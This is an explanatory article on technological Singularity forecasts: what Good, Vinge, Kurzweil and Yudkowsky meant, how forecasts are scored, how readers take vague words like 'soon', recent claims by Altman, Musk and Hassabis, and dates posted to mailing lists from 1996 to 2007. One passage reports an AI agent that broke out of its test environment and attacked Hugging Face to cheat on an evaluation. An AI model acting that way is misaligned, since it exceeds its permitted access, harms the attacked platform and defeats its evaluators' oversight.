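# Forecasts that the Singularity is "very near": what they meant, how they turned out, and how to read a five-to-ten-year horizon

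## What Singularity forecasts predict, and how a forecast is stated

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical future event in which people use technology to create an intelligence greater than their own, and radical change follows. Most writers on the subject expect that intelligence to be a computer program, though some have enhanced human brains in mind. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s and got its name in the 1980s, and people have put dates on the event almost from the start. Those dates are hard to compare because writers use "Singularity" for different events and state their forecasts in forms ranging from a single year to "soon".

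In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as x = 0 for 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks to zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their laws break down. Its use for human history starts with the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge (1993) quotes the recollection in *Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

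### Three ideas under one name

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument that many later forecasts rely on. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, who quotes the passage, thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good also guessed that the machine would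 contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how today's AI systems work.

Good's argument does not establish how fast intelligence would grow, because each round of improvement might be small, or harder than the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of advanced AI and an advocate of Good's idea, used the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction to explain when a true explosion would occur. Each improvement has to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggers 0.9 others, a single initial improvement leads to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than a hundred, and growth continues until some physical limit stops it.

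How long a round takes depends on what the machines have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves its own software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that expands chip production. The software loop is the quickest because it needs only a new training run, so an explosion that could run on software alone would be much faster than one that had to wait for new chip factories.

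Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the Singularity its modern name and a different emphasis. For him the event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route. Computers, or large networks together with their users, might become superhumanly intelligent. People might also link themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge was most interested in the effect on foresight. He reported that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate carefully from real technology kept running into something unknowable. Neither an author nor a forecaster can work out what beings much cleverer than themselves would do.

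Vinge had a date range in mind too, but a reader can accept everything in his concept of the Singularity and still reject his timing. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wanted the concept to be discussed seriously, and he invited 34 people to comment on it. Thirteen did, and two weeks of open argument followed on a mailing list, as Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered in a message that Hanson (1998) forwarded to the list. He reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues for "another few years", and that the progress it brings would be harder to understand than any in the past. Hanson was disappointed, and concluded that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon the event would come and how fast things would change afterwards, but that these were not part of the concept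 and Vinge would not defend them.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, bases his forecast on the pace of technology in general. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each advance makes the next one easier, so progress is exponential. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period during which change becomes so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In his account, growth rates stay finite, and the curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced themselves. He expects most of the dramatic change to come from people merging with their machines, whereas Good and Vinge worried that machines would leave people behind.

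These ideas are compatible in their modest forms. Technology does build on itself, smarter minds would be hard to predict, and they could help build still smarter ones. Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools (Kurzweil's "accelerating change", Vinge's "event horizon" and Good's "intelligence explosion") and pointed out that their strong forms contradict one another. The strong form of accelerating change is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. The strong form of the event horizon is that the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable, in which case no curve can predict what happens after that point. And if an intelligence explosion moves research from the speed of neurons to the speed of transistors, progress will no longer follow the old curve. Extending Moore's law, the regular growth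 in the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099 therefore contradicts both the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools.

Yudkowsky had been complaining for years about the mixture of meanings. Yudkowsky (2001), a mailing-list post that reproduced his letter of March 2000 to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, objected to a columnist's use of "Singularity" for the rapid pace of change. It traced how the word's meaning had changed. Vinge had meant a breakdown in understanding. Others then tried to calculate when it would come, most famously by working out when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. Still others asked what happens once AIs do the research. If computing speed doubles in two years, and the researchers run on the computers, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum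 2 + 1 + ½ + … is four years, so on paper speed becomes infinite on a particular day. After that, people began to treat any graph that ran to infinity as evidence. One such curve, fitted to world population, reached infinity in 2029, although it had nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky eventually advised readers of his own website to forget the word.

The meaning of "singularity" is still changing. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", and ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took this to mean that AI could now improve itself. In December Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". The term has no agreed measurable threshold, as Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, so it is hard to tell whether Altman had changed his mind or was just using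 different words.

### Which event the date belongs to

A single author may give different dates for different events, and Kurzweil is the standard example. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who exchange text messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Kurzweil treats passing as the mark of human-level AI. In a set of questions and answers about his 2005 book, he called the arrival of such machines "just the precursor" and dated the Singularity itself to 2045, so a newspaper headline saying he predicts "the Singularity by 2029" is wrong by sixteen years. He defined the Singularity there by computing power, predicting that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

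AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* questions this threshold. On Kurzweil's own numbers, the computers built each year would already equal all living human brains in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why that would not be disruptive or why the Singularity should require a billion times as much. The billionfold figure looks arbitrary as a definition of the event, though it might serve as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should surely have happened.

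Kurzweil has also changed the wording of his forecasts while keeping the same dates, so anyone who scores them has to decide which version to use. *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017) quotes him as predicting that in 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that minds will be extended "many millions-fold" by the same year. His forecast for 2029 has become more demanding. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of an interview with him, passing the Turing test now only matches an ordinary person, and the machine of 2029 should have expertise in thousands of fields.

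Across the literature, four kinds of event get dates:

- A machine passes a Turing test.
- Human-level AI arrives, meaning a machine that matches people across nearly all intellectual work.
- Superintelligence arrives, meaning a machine or an enhanced mind that far surpasses people. This is Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's Singularity.
- Society undergoes the upheaval that people expect superintelligence to bring.

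Superintelligent machines cannot come before human-level AI, because a machine that far surpasses people at everything also matches them. The two could arrive at almost the same moment, and Vinge expected only a short gap. Enhanced human brains, however, could produce superhuman intelligence without human-level AI. An intelligence explosion could also begin before human-level AI, since a program that was excellent at AI research but poor at most other work might be enough to start one.

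The Turing test is harder to place, because its timing depends on how demanding the test is. Human-level AI should be able to pass it, since conversation is among the things people do. But a program might pass a short, casual test and still fail at much other work, so that version would come before human-level AI. Kurzweil has a demanding version in mind. A program that solved every mathematics problem instantly would reveal that it was a machine, so one able to pass would have to hide abilities beyond those of the best people in most fields. On his reading, machines will already be well past human level in many respects when they pass the test.

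In these forecasts, upheaval can come before or after superintelligence. Good and Vinge treat radical upheaval as an effect of superintelligence, so it comes last. But Vinge also expected earlier symptoms, including the automation of increasingly high-level jobs and, eventually, real technological unemployment. Mass layoffs would therefore be consistent with an approaching Singularity but would not show that one had occurred.

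Because these events come in order, a later one can't be more likely by a given date than an earlier one it depends on. Leaving aside superintelligence reached through enhanced human brains, someone who gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 can give superintelligence at most 40% by that date, and should normally give it less. Evidence that AI will soon pass a Turing test or reach human level is weaker evidence that the later events are close.

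### How a forecast is stated

A point forecast names one date, as Kurzweil does with 2045. It gives no hint of how far out the forecaster expects to be. An interval names an earliest and a latest date: Vinge would have been surprised by a Singularity before 2005 or after 2030. That is more informative, though "surprised" might cover a 5% chance or a 30% one. The most useful forecasts attach probabilities to years. Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster spreads her belief about the arrival of human-level AI like this:

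| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 10% | 65% |
| 2032–2041 | 20% in total | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

Her most likely year for human-level AI is 2028. Her median is 2030, the year by which she gives it at least even odds of having arrived. She puts the chance that it arrives from 2028 to 2031 at 55%. These statements all describe the same forecast, but "most likely 2028" sounds much bolder than "even odds by 2030", even though she thinks it 70% likely that 2028 will end without human-level AI. Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided in this way, because the technology can arrive decades late but only a few years early.

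Good's 1965 forecast does well by this standard. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The forecast includes an event, a latest date and a minimum probability, so it implies a median no later than 2000.

A forecast's horizon is the time between the day it is made and the date it names. In 2005, Kurzweil forecast the Singularity for 2045, a horizon of forty years. When he repeated that date in 2024, the horizon was twenty-one years.

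A resolution criterion is the observable condition that settles whether a forecast came true. Turing never specified how to run his test, so when Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, the two had to write their own rules. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets them out. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours on each candidate, for a total of 24 hours. Such details affect the odds. In September 2025, forecasters answering *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a question on the prediction-pooling site Metaculus, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. On a separate question about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the site's central date was 11 April 2029, with a range from September 2026 to December 2033.

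Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy of them occur, she is well calibrated at that level. Judging this takes many forecasts, because a single event that she called 70% likely and that didn't happen is only weak evidence that she is poorly calibrated.

The log score gives each forecast a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. If human-level AI arrives by 2035, someone who had given that an 80% chance scores 0.22, someone at 50% scores 0.69 and someone at 20% scores 1.61. A forecaster who had called it impossible gets an infinite penalty. Exaggerating raises the expected penalty. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects a penalty of about 0.61 if she reports 70%, and about 0.76 if she reports 90%.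 Calculating the score requires a probability and a deadline, so a forecast of "soon" has no log score until someone decides how many years it covers.

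## What "near", "soon" and "imminent" meant in calendar years

Writers who called the Singularity near meant anything from ten to forty years away. Some gave the figure in the same paragraph, some gave it elsewhere, and some never gave one. Readers have to look beyond the often-quoted phrase for a year, a number of years, or at least a longer period next to which the wait seems short.

### What the authors meant

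In the opening paragraph of his 1993 essay, Vinge described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as "imminent", and he soon estimated that it would happen within the next thirty years. He noted that, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can't be checked unless readers know when the thirty years began. Someone who read the sentence in 1993 would count to 2023, while someone who found it online in 2010 might count to 2040. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave a window in calendar years, from 2005 to 2030.

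The window runs from twelve to thirty-seven years after the essay, so it allows the event to come up to seven years later than Vinge's thirty-year estimate. Further on, he wrote that he would rather watch these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". The window is the forecast to judge him by, because he wrote it to be specific. He also admitted that the Singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, hardware progress could level off in the early 2000s and no machine would ever "wake up".

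"Near" in the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book meant forty years, until 2045, slightly longer than the far end of Vinge's "imminent". Kurzweil kept that date in his 2024 sequel, so the wait was shorter only because time had passed. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* nevertheless says he "cut his timeline" in the sequel.

*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996) placed the event "at some point in the near future". Clemmensen meant about ten years, but the essay gives no date, so someone who had only the essay could not have known when the forecast became overdue. The closest it comes to a date is his opinion that the hardware of 1996 was probably good enough and only new software was missing. The essay is much more exact about what would follow. Once a partnership of people and networked computers became modestly more intelligent than the cleverest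 human, he expected it to rewrite its own software and make full use of the internet's computers within hours, then get control of the factories it wanted within three weeks.

On his website, Yudkowsky wrote that technology would break the upper limit on intelligence "very shortly – on a historical scale, that is". His scale was the few tens of thousands of years for which the limit has held. A century is about 0.3% of 30,000 years, so the phrase fits a wait of ten or a hundred years equally well. The forecast therefore can't be scored, though Yudkowsky did warn readers that he wasn't using "very shortly" in its everyday sense.

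Urgent wording is a poor guide to how soon the Singularity was forecast. "Imminent" covered up to thirty-seven years, while the milder "near future" meant ten.

### What readers understand

Researchers do not seem to have tested how many years readers take "soon" or "near" to mean in a technology forecast. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other vague time words, forecasts of natural hazards, and words for probability.

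*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) covers four expressions about the past: "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". It uses judgements the team had collected from English speakers about six events, ranging from brushing one's teeth to getting married. A participant learned, for example, that Tom's birthday was one day ago, then rated the statement that Tom had his birthday recently. A hundred people answered for each event, at seven distances in time.

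The researchers then fitted a model in which each expression keeps one fixed meaning and each event has its own time scale, σ. For an event that happened a time t ago, the model calculates Φ(t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is 0.5 for an event happening now and approaches 1 as t grows. "Recently" fits best when this result is near 0.45, and the fit falls off along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.09. Under the fitted time scales, "recently" drops to half its maximum fit about two hours after someone brushes their teeth, a month after a birthday, and seven and a half months after a wedding. The time scale for marriage is about 2,500 times the one for tooth-brushing.

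Earlier work that Kenneweg and colleagues cite attributes such differences to how long an event usually lasts and how often it happens. The Singularity has no usual length or frequency, so readers have to choose their own comparison. A reader who compares it to a product launch might take "soon" to mean a year or two, while one who compares it to the origin of *Homo sapiens* might accept two centuries. The experiment covered the past, not the future, but if its result holds for both, it would explain how an author and a reader can agree that the Singularity is "near" and still expect it decades apart.

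Time expressions are not much easier to interpret when no event is attached. For *An open dataset of Chinese duration expressions* (2025), Zhang, Niu and colleagues asked people to give a number and a unit of time for 84 Chinese expressions, without naming an event. The average answers ranged from under two minutes to more than a hundred years. Only 47 people, most of them young, gave usable estimates. The researchers noted that little was known about how people convert such expressions into numbers.

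Readers can also misjudge a forecast that has a deadline. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues describe earlier research in which people who saw a ten-year forecast judged the event less likely to happen today than in year ten. In their own experiments, both scientists and non-scientists showed the same tendency for periods of under a week. Writing "within the next" instead of "in the next" reduced the effect for long periods but not for short ones. Many readers will therefore probably take "in the next ten years" to mean "in about ten years".

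Assuming that a predicted event will come late in the forecast period can be dangerous with a volcano, because people may underestimate the risk of an eruption today. With human-level AI the assumption may be partly right, since systems improve every year and a late year in the period could well be more likely than the first. But if a forecaster says "in the next ten years" while privately expecting it in three, many readers will plan for ten.

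The probability attached to a deadline is just as easy to misread. In 2007 and 2008, New Zealand rehearsed its response to an imaginary eruption in Auckland, and one bulletin warned that an eruption was "likely in the next 2-3 days". *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events* (Doyle, Johnston and colleagues, 2011) discusses how emergency managers might have interpreted "likely". It cites a 1988 experiment in which people took the word to mean a 67% probability on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so one person might read it as 51% and another as 83%. People also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is more severe, so they take a "slight chance" of cancer to be more probable than a "slight chance" of a sprained ankle. Few outcomes are as drastic as the Singularity, so readers may take "it could come soon" to mean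 a higher probability than the author intended.

Numbers remove some of this confusion, but only if people read the probability together with its period. In *Uncertainty and decision making*, participants read eruption forecasts and decided whether to evacuate a hypothetical town. Many of them misunderstood how the probability related to the period, and they ordered more evacuations in the less likely of two scenarios. A 30% chance within two years is a much higher risk than a 30% chance within ten. If the risk stayed the same in each two-year period, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

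Vague wording may also help the person who uses it, since someone who says "soon" without naming a year can't miss a deadline. *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* suggests that vague expressions persuade partly because they avoid precise content that a listener could recognise as false, though it presents this as an idea that still needed experimental support.

### Targets and conditional forecasts

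Some statements name a year without predicting that anything will happen by then. The best-known example is *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which went online on 1 January 2000. It describes how to build a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better, but he wrote that he was "not projecting the course of the future, but describing how to change it", and that 2010 was "not the most likely date".

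Yudkowsky set the date because he feared that nanotechnology, machinery built with atomic precision, would lead to a war that could destroy humanity, and he wanted a superhuman AI to exist first. He thought nobody could count on finishing the AI by 2005 or on having until 2020 to build it. The target therefore depended on how soon the danger might arrive, whereas a forecast would depend on how hard it is to build the AI. If he had learned that nanotechnology was twenty years further away, he could have moved the target to 2030 without changing his mind about AI.

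People rarely target a date they consider impossible, so Yudkowsky presumably gave 2010 at least a small chance. But when 2010 passed without a Singularity, the plan had missed its target, which is different from a failed prediction. His estimates of what he expected, which he revised several times, are a separate matter.

Yudkowsky's target was also conditional. When he announced the plan on a mailing list, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." He did not define "soon". The plan, which called for volunteers to write the core software and for a whole industry to grow up around it, went out of date quickly. After his research organisation, the Singularity Institute, was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the document was obsolete because a private team might be able to build a seed AI with fewer resources.

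In the 2000s, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel put the Singularity ten years away "if we really, really try". To turn this conditional forecast into a forecast of what will happen, a reader has to estimate how likely that effort is. Suppose an all-out effort would give a 60% chance of success within ten years, and anything less would give 5%. If the chance of an all-out effort is 20%, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%. Reporting the forecast without its condition would overstate that chance as 60%.

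If the condition of such a forecast isn't met, the forecast is neither right nor wrong. "Really, really try" makes this a serious weakness, because a disappointed forecaster can always say that the world didn't try hard enough. If the forecast had specified an amount of money or a number of researchers, other people could have checked whether the condition was met.

### Claims that the Singularity has begun

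Since 2025 several prominent people in AI have gone beyond "near" and said that the Singularity is here or about to arrive. In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and added that humanity was close to building superintelligence. In July 2026 he said that we were in the singularity, and in December that we were on the eve of it. Taken literally, these last two statements are in the wrong order, because the later one puts the singularity in the future. The event horizon remark is consistent with the December statement, since a traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon, the boundary of no return, before reaching the singularity.

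The statements fit together better if they refer to different events. Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* that people in AI use "takeoff" for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. But Altman was thinking of researchers who use AI to speed up their own work, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. In the December interview, which Sanders covers, he described full self-improvement as a button that people had not yet pushed. He was not very confident that nothing would go wrong if they did, and he wanted limits on how fast and how far the process could go. "On the eve" may therefore mean "before people decide to push the button", in which case the timing depends partly on whether anyone imposes those limits.

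The 2025 essay contains dated forecasts, though not of the Singularity. Altman expected that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 "may" bring robots that do tasks in the real world. The first forecast came true when AI models solved open problems in mathematics in 2026. His description of the 2030s is much harder to get wrong, because he wrote that they may not be wildly different in the most important ways but will probably be wildly different in other very important ways.

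Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and runs Tesla, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in July 2026, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including an incident in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Musk repeated the claim on 22 November. In a news item that the forum user srmanuel (2026) reposted as *Welcome to the Singularity*, he uses that phrase for both the arrival of "unequivocal super intelligence" and a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving software. The safety improvement does not meet any of the usual definitions of a Singularity.

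Neither Altman nor Musk named a measurable threshold that AI had crossed. Critics replied that the Singularity had not arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI would have to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. The models that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in Live Science, used Good's idea of a machine far beyond human experts as his standard and called the claim that AI had already met it "laughable". Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thought the break-out showed only poor network security. Both sides accept that the break-out happened, and much of their disagreement is about what would count as a Singularity.

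The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that an exponential curve always looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so feeling that we are at a critical point is no evidence that we are at one. Altman had made almost the same observation about the curve in 2025, to reassure readers that living through the change would feel manageable. Seth's conclusion is mathematically sound, because a quantity that doubles every year does so everywhere on its curve, and no point on the curve is special. Anyone who says that the Singularity has begun therefore needs some other reason for choosing this year.

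Live Science also lists Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, among those who think the Singularity is in its early stages. He has been far more specific about human-level AI, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence). He used to say it was at least five to ten years away, but early in 2026 he shortened this to three to five (程, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, 2026). In June he repeated that estimate, with a margin of error of no more than one year. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that AGI would come "soon", in two to three years (澎湃新闻, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, 2026).

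Hassabis's June 2026 forecast of three to five years meant mid-2029 to mid-2031. His October forecast of two to three years meant late 2028 to late 2029. The wait shortened by more than the four months that had passed, because he had made his earliest date about eight months earlier and his latest about twenty months earlier.

He has also named a threshold, which he calls the Einstein test. Researchers would give a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901, and it would pass if it worked out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. This is a test for human-level AI, so it would not settle whether the Singularity has begun, but people could run it and agree on the result.

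### Questions to ask about any such claim

A reader who meets a new claim that the Singularity is near can ask five questions:

- Which event does the author mean? If the answer is human-level AI, the date is not a date for superintelligence.
- When did the author make the claim? The years run from that day, and copies can mislead. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick reposted Clemmensen's 1996 essay to a mailing list in January 2002, when "the near future" was already six years old.
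- What is the latest date? This is the point at which the author should admit to having been wrong.
- Does the claim depend on a condition, such as funding or the absence of regulation, and could an outsider tell whether the condition held?
- Does the author expect the event by that date, or only hope to achieve it?

Hassabis's October statement does well here. The event is human-level AI, the latest date is October 2029, and he presented it as what he expects. He gave no condition in October, but in April he had called computing power the biggest bottleneck, so a chip shortage is an obvious way the forecast could fail. The statement mainly lacks a probability. Altman's "on the eve of the singularity" does much worse, because the event is unclear and there is no latest date. If nothing has happened by 2035, Altman could still make the same claim. According to Sanders, he brought up 2029 only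 as a year he could not foresee with any confidence.

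## The dates technologists gave between 1996 and 2007

Between 1996 and 2007, people who took the Singularity seriously predicted dates from 2006 to about 2150. Few expected it within ten years. Most of the surviving predictions put it twelve to fifty years away, and in surveys from the period, people with no particular attachment to the idea expected it to take even longer.

Many of the dates come from two mailing lists. The Extropians list belonged to a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. SL4, which Yudkowsky started in 2000, was for people who already accepted the idea of a Singularity and wanted to discuss it in more depth. Members often gave a date in a sentence or two, without much thought, so a post is weaker evidence of a settled opinion than an article or a book. But the archives show when each message was sent, which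 makes the horizon easy to calculate.

### The mailing lists

Dan Clemmensen had the earliest deadline. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001), he told the Extropians that in 1996 he had predicted a Singularity by 2006, and that he still thought so. He designed data-communications systems, and he joked that only the inertia of the cable and phone companies could delay the Singularity. In the same message he recalled telling another member to disregard any prediction made more than a year in advance.

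In January 2002 a list member named Rafal Smigrodzki mentioned a Singularity that "comes as predicted in 2006", the best-known near date on the list. Yudkowsky replied that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who predicted this. Clemmensen then warned that the year was arbitrary, because in 1996 he had only said "within ten years". He called 2006 a guess, though "not completely ridiculous".

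Members had compared their dates in October 2001. Spike Jones, who expected about fifty more years before a "hard takeoff" (a Singularity in which machine intelligence races ahead almost at once), asked whether there was a term for people who made no plans more than eight or ten years ahead. Clemmensen answered that members divided themselves mainly by projected date. He was still "on track for 2006", he thought Yudkowsky favoured 2008, and he put most "mainstream" projections between 2020 and 2050, though his impression was that newer ones were closer, at 2015 to 2020. By "mainstream" he presumably meant the usual view among people who expected a Singularity at all, and even for them the middle of the 2020 to 2050 range was more than thirty years away.

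Other members' dates mostly fell in or near that range. In January 2003 Dani Eder gave SL4 a range of 2015 to 2030, based on when computing would become cheaper than human brainpower. Another member, Michael LaTorra, thought the approach reasonable but the inputs too uncertain to narrow the date much. Ten years earlier, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, Eder had argued for 2035. In July 2002 a member of the Extropians list quoted Harvey Newstrom as expecting a hard Singularity around 2027, and objected that even this was "very, very, optimistic".

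Some people were also willing to bet against the near dates. In March 2002 a member called Harvey offered to bet $10,000 that the Singularity would not occur by 1 January 2010, against as many people as wanted to take him on. Finney (2002) quotes the offer, which depended on the two sides agreeing on what the Singularity was.

The most committed group gave earlier dates. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* defined a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the Singularity and works to produce it, not just someone who expects it. He wrote that Singularitarians' predicted dates ranged from the time of writing to about 2030. The FAQ is undated, but it refers readers to SL4, so Worley wrote this version in 2000 or later. The nearest predictions of a hard takeoff were for 2005 to 2010, and the more conservative ones extended to 2030, also the end of Vinge's window.

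Worley added that most Singularitarians agreed that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, a disaster had probably prevented it, either permanently or for a very long time. This makes their position easier to test than most, because if 2031 arrives with neither a Singularity nor a catastrophe, they were wrong. Worley did leave some room for delay, because he thought that by 2040 at the latest, computers should be fast enough to find a working AI by trying enormous numbers of programs.

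### Yudkowsky's estimates

Yudkowsky's dates are the hardest to establish, because other people's memories of them differ from his messages. Fehlinger (2001), in *What's in store for 2008?*, remembered the date moving from 2035, when Fehlinger would be 83, to 2025 and then to 2008, when he would still be paying off his mortgage. He was replying to a list of positions that Yudkowsky had changed over the years, in which the date of the Singularity had "moved from 2025 to 2008".

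In October 1997 Yudkowsky named 2008 as the most probable year for the Singularity, based on extrapolating the rate at which published forecasts seemed to be getting earlier. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet" and found the result "strangely compelling", so it is unclear how seriously he meant it.

The 2035 that Fehlinger remembered may have been a date for human-equivalent computers rather than for the Singularity. In September 1998 Hanson quoted a passage from Yudkowsky's website in which computers would reach human-equivalent levels in roughly 2035 "at the old rate of progress", meaning progress by unenhanced human minds. AI Impacts reports a different figure, 2021, from a Yudkowsky essay that it dates to 1996. If the passage Hanson quoted comes from the same essay, Yudkowsky probably changed the number in a later revision.

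Another date, attributed to Yudkowsky, seems to be a misunderstanding. In *When Singularity?*, Smigrodzki (2002) told Yudkowsky that he had searched the archives and found a January 2001 prediction by Yudkowsky that put the Singularity "between 2008 and 2025". Yudkowsky didn't remember the prediction but took Smigrodzki's word for it. Fehlinger had quoted the line about moving from 2025 to 2008 that same month. Smigrodzki may well have found that line and mistaken a change of mind for a range.

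Yudkowsky gave his clearest forecast in the October 2001 thread. After Clemmensen attributed 2008 to him, Yudkowsky answered that he was "quantitative and probabilistic" and thought of the date as a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that the world would go on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war or a violent campaign against technology, and that the Singularity Institute would exist.

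By "below 5% at 2020", Yudkowsky probably meant the chance of a Singularity at any time after 2020, rather than in that particular year. In a message the next day, he wrote that 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", which leaves a tenth for everything outside the range, or about 5% on each side if it was split evenly. He would extend the range to 2025 if there were no organised effort to bring the Singularity about, so he thought such an effort could bring the far end forward by about five years.

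Yudkowsky also dismissed later dates, calling a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, barring a catastrophe that destroyed technology. The researcher Eugene Leitl had joked that forecasters who say 2040 or 2050 can escape embarrassment by moving into an old people's home or cryonic storage. Yudkowsky agreed that some people choose late dates to avoid looking foolish. He said "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong," and accepted that his own forecast would be tested.

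In January 2002 Yudkowsky gave a range of 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015". He later explained that his real guess was 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it at both ends until a Singularity outside the range seemed unlikely. His estimate hardly changed between 1997 and 2002, and 2008 was always the year he thought most likely, or among the most likely.

He then became much warier of predictions. By May 2006 a correspondent on SL4 described him as very sceptical of them, and Yudkowsky replied that popular futurism was in too bad a state for him to repair. He later asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he did not share. This request covers the curve of October 2001 but not the range of January 2002, an almost identical forecast he gave three weeks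 after the cut-off. His change of mind is a good reason not to attribute the old view to him today, but the forecasts still belong in a record of what people expected at the time.

List members disagreed about whether such dates keep receding. In the 1997 exchange Hal Finney, a programmer and regular on the list, said the Singularity always seemed to stay twenty to thirty years away, as AI had since the 1950s. He thought people could guess what technology would do over the next ten years but had no real idea beyond twenty, so they tended to predict wonders at that distance. Yudkowsky answered, "2008? How safe is that?" This was a fair reply, because 2008 was only eleven years away and he could expect to be around to answer for the date.

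As far as Clemmensen could tell in January 2002, everyone who had changed their predicted date for the Singularity had moved it earlier. Yudkowsky's change from 2025 to 2008 and Eder's from 2035 to 2015–2030 both fit this. But a mailing list is a poor place to check the claim, because someone who decided that the Singularity was a century away would have less reason to stay subscribed and post the new date.

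### Dates in articles, interviews and talks

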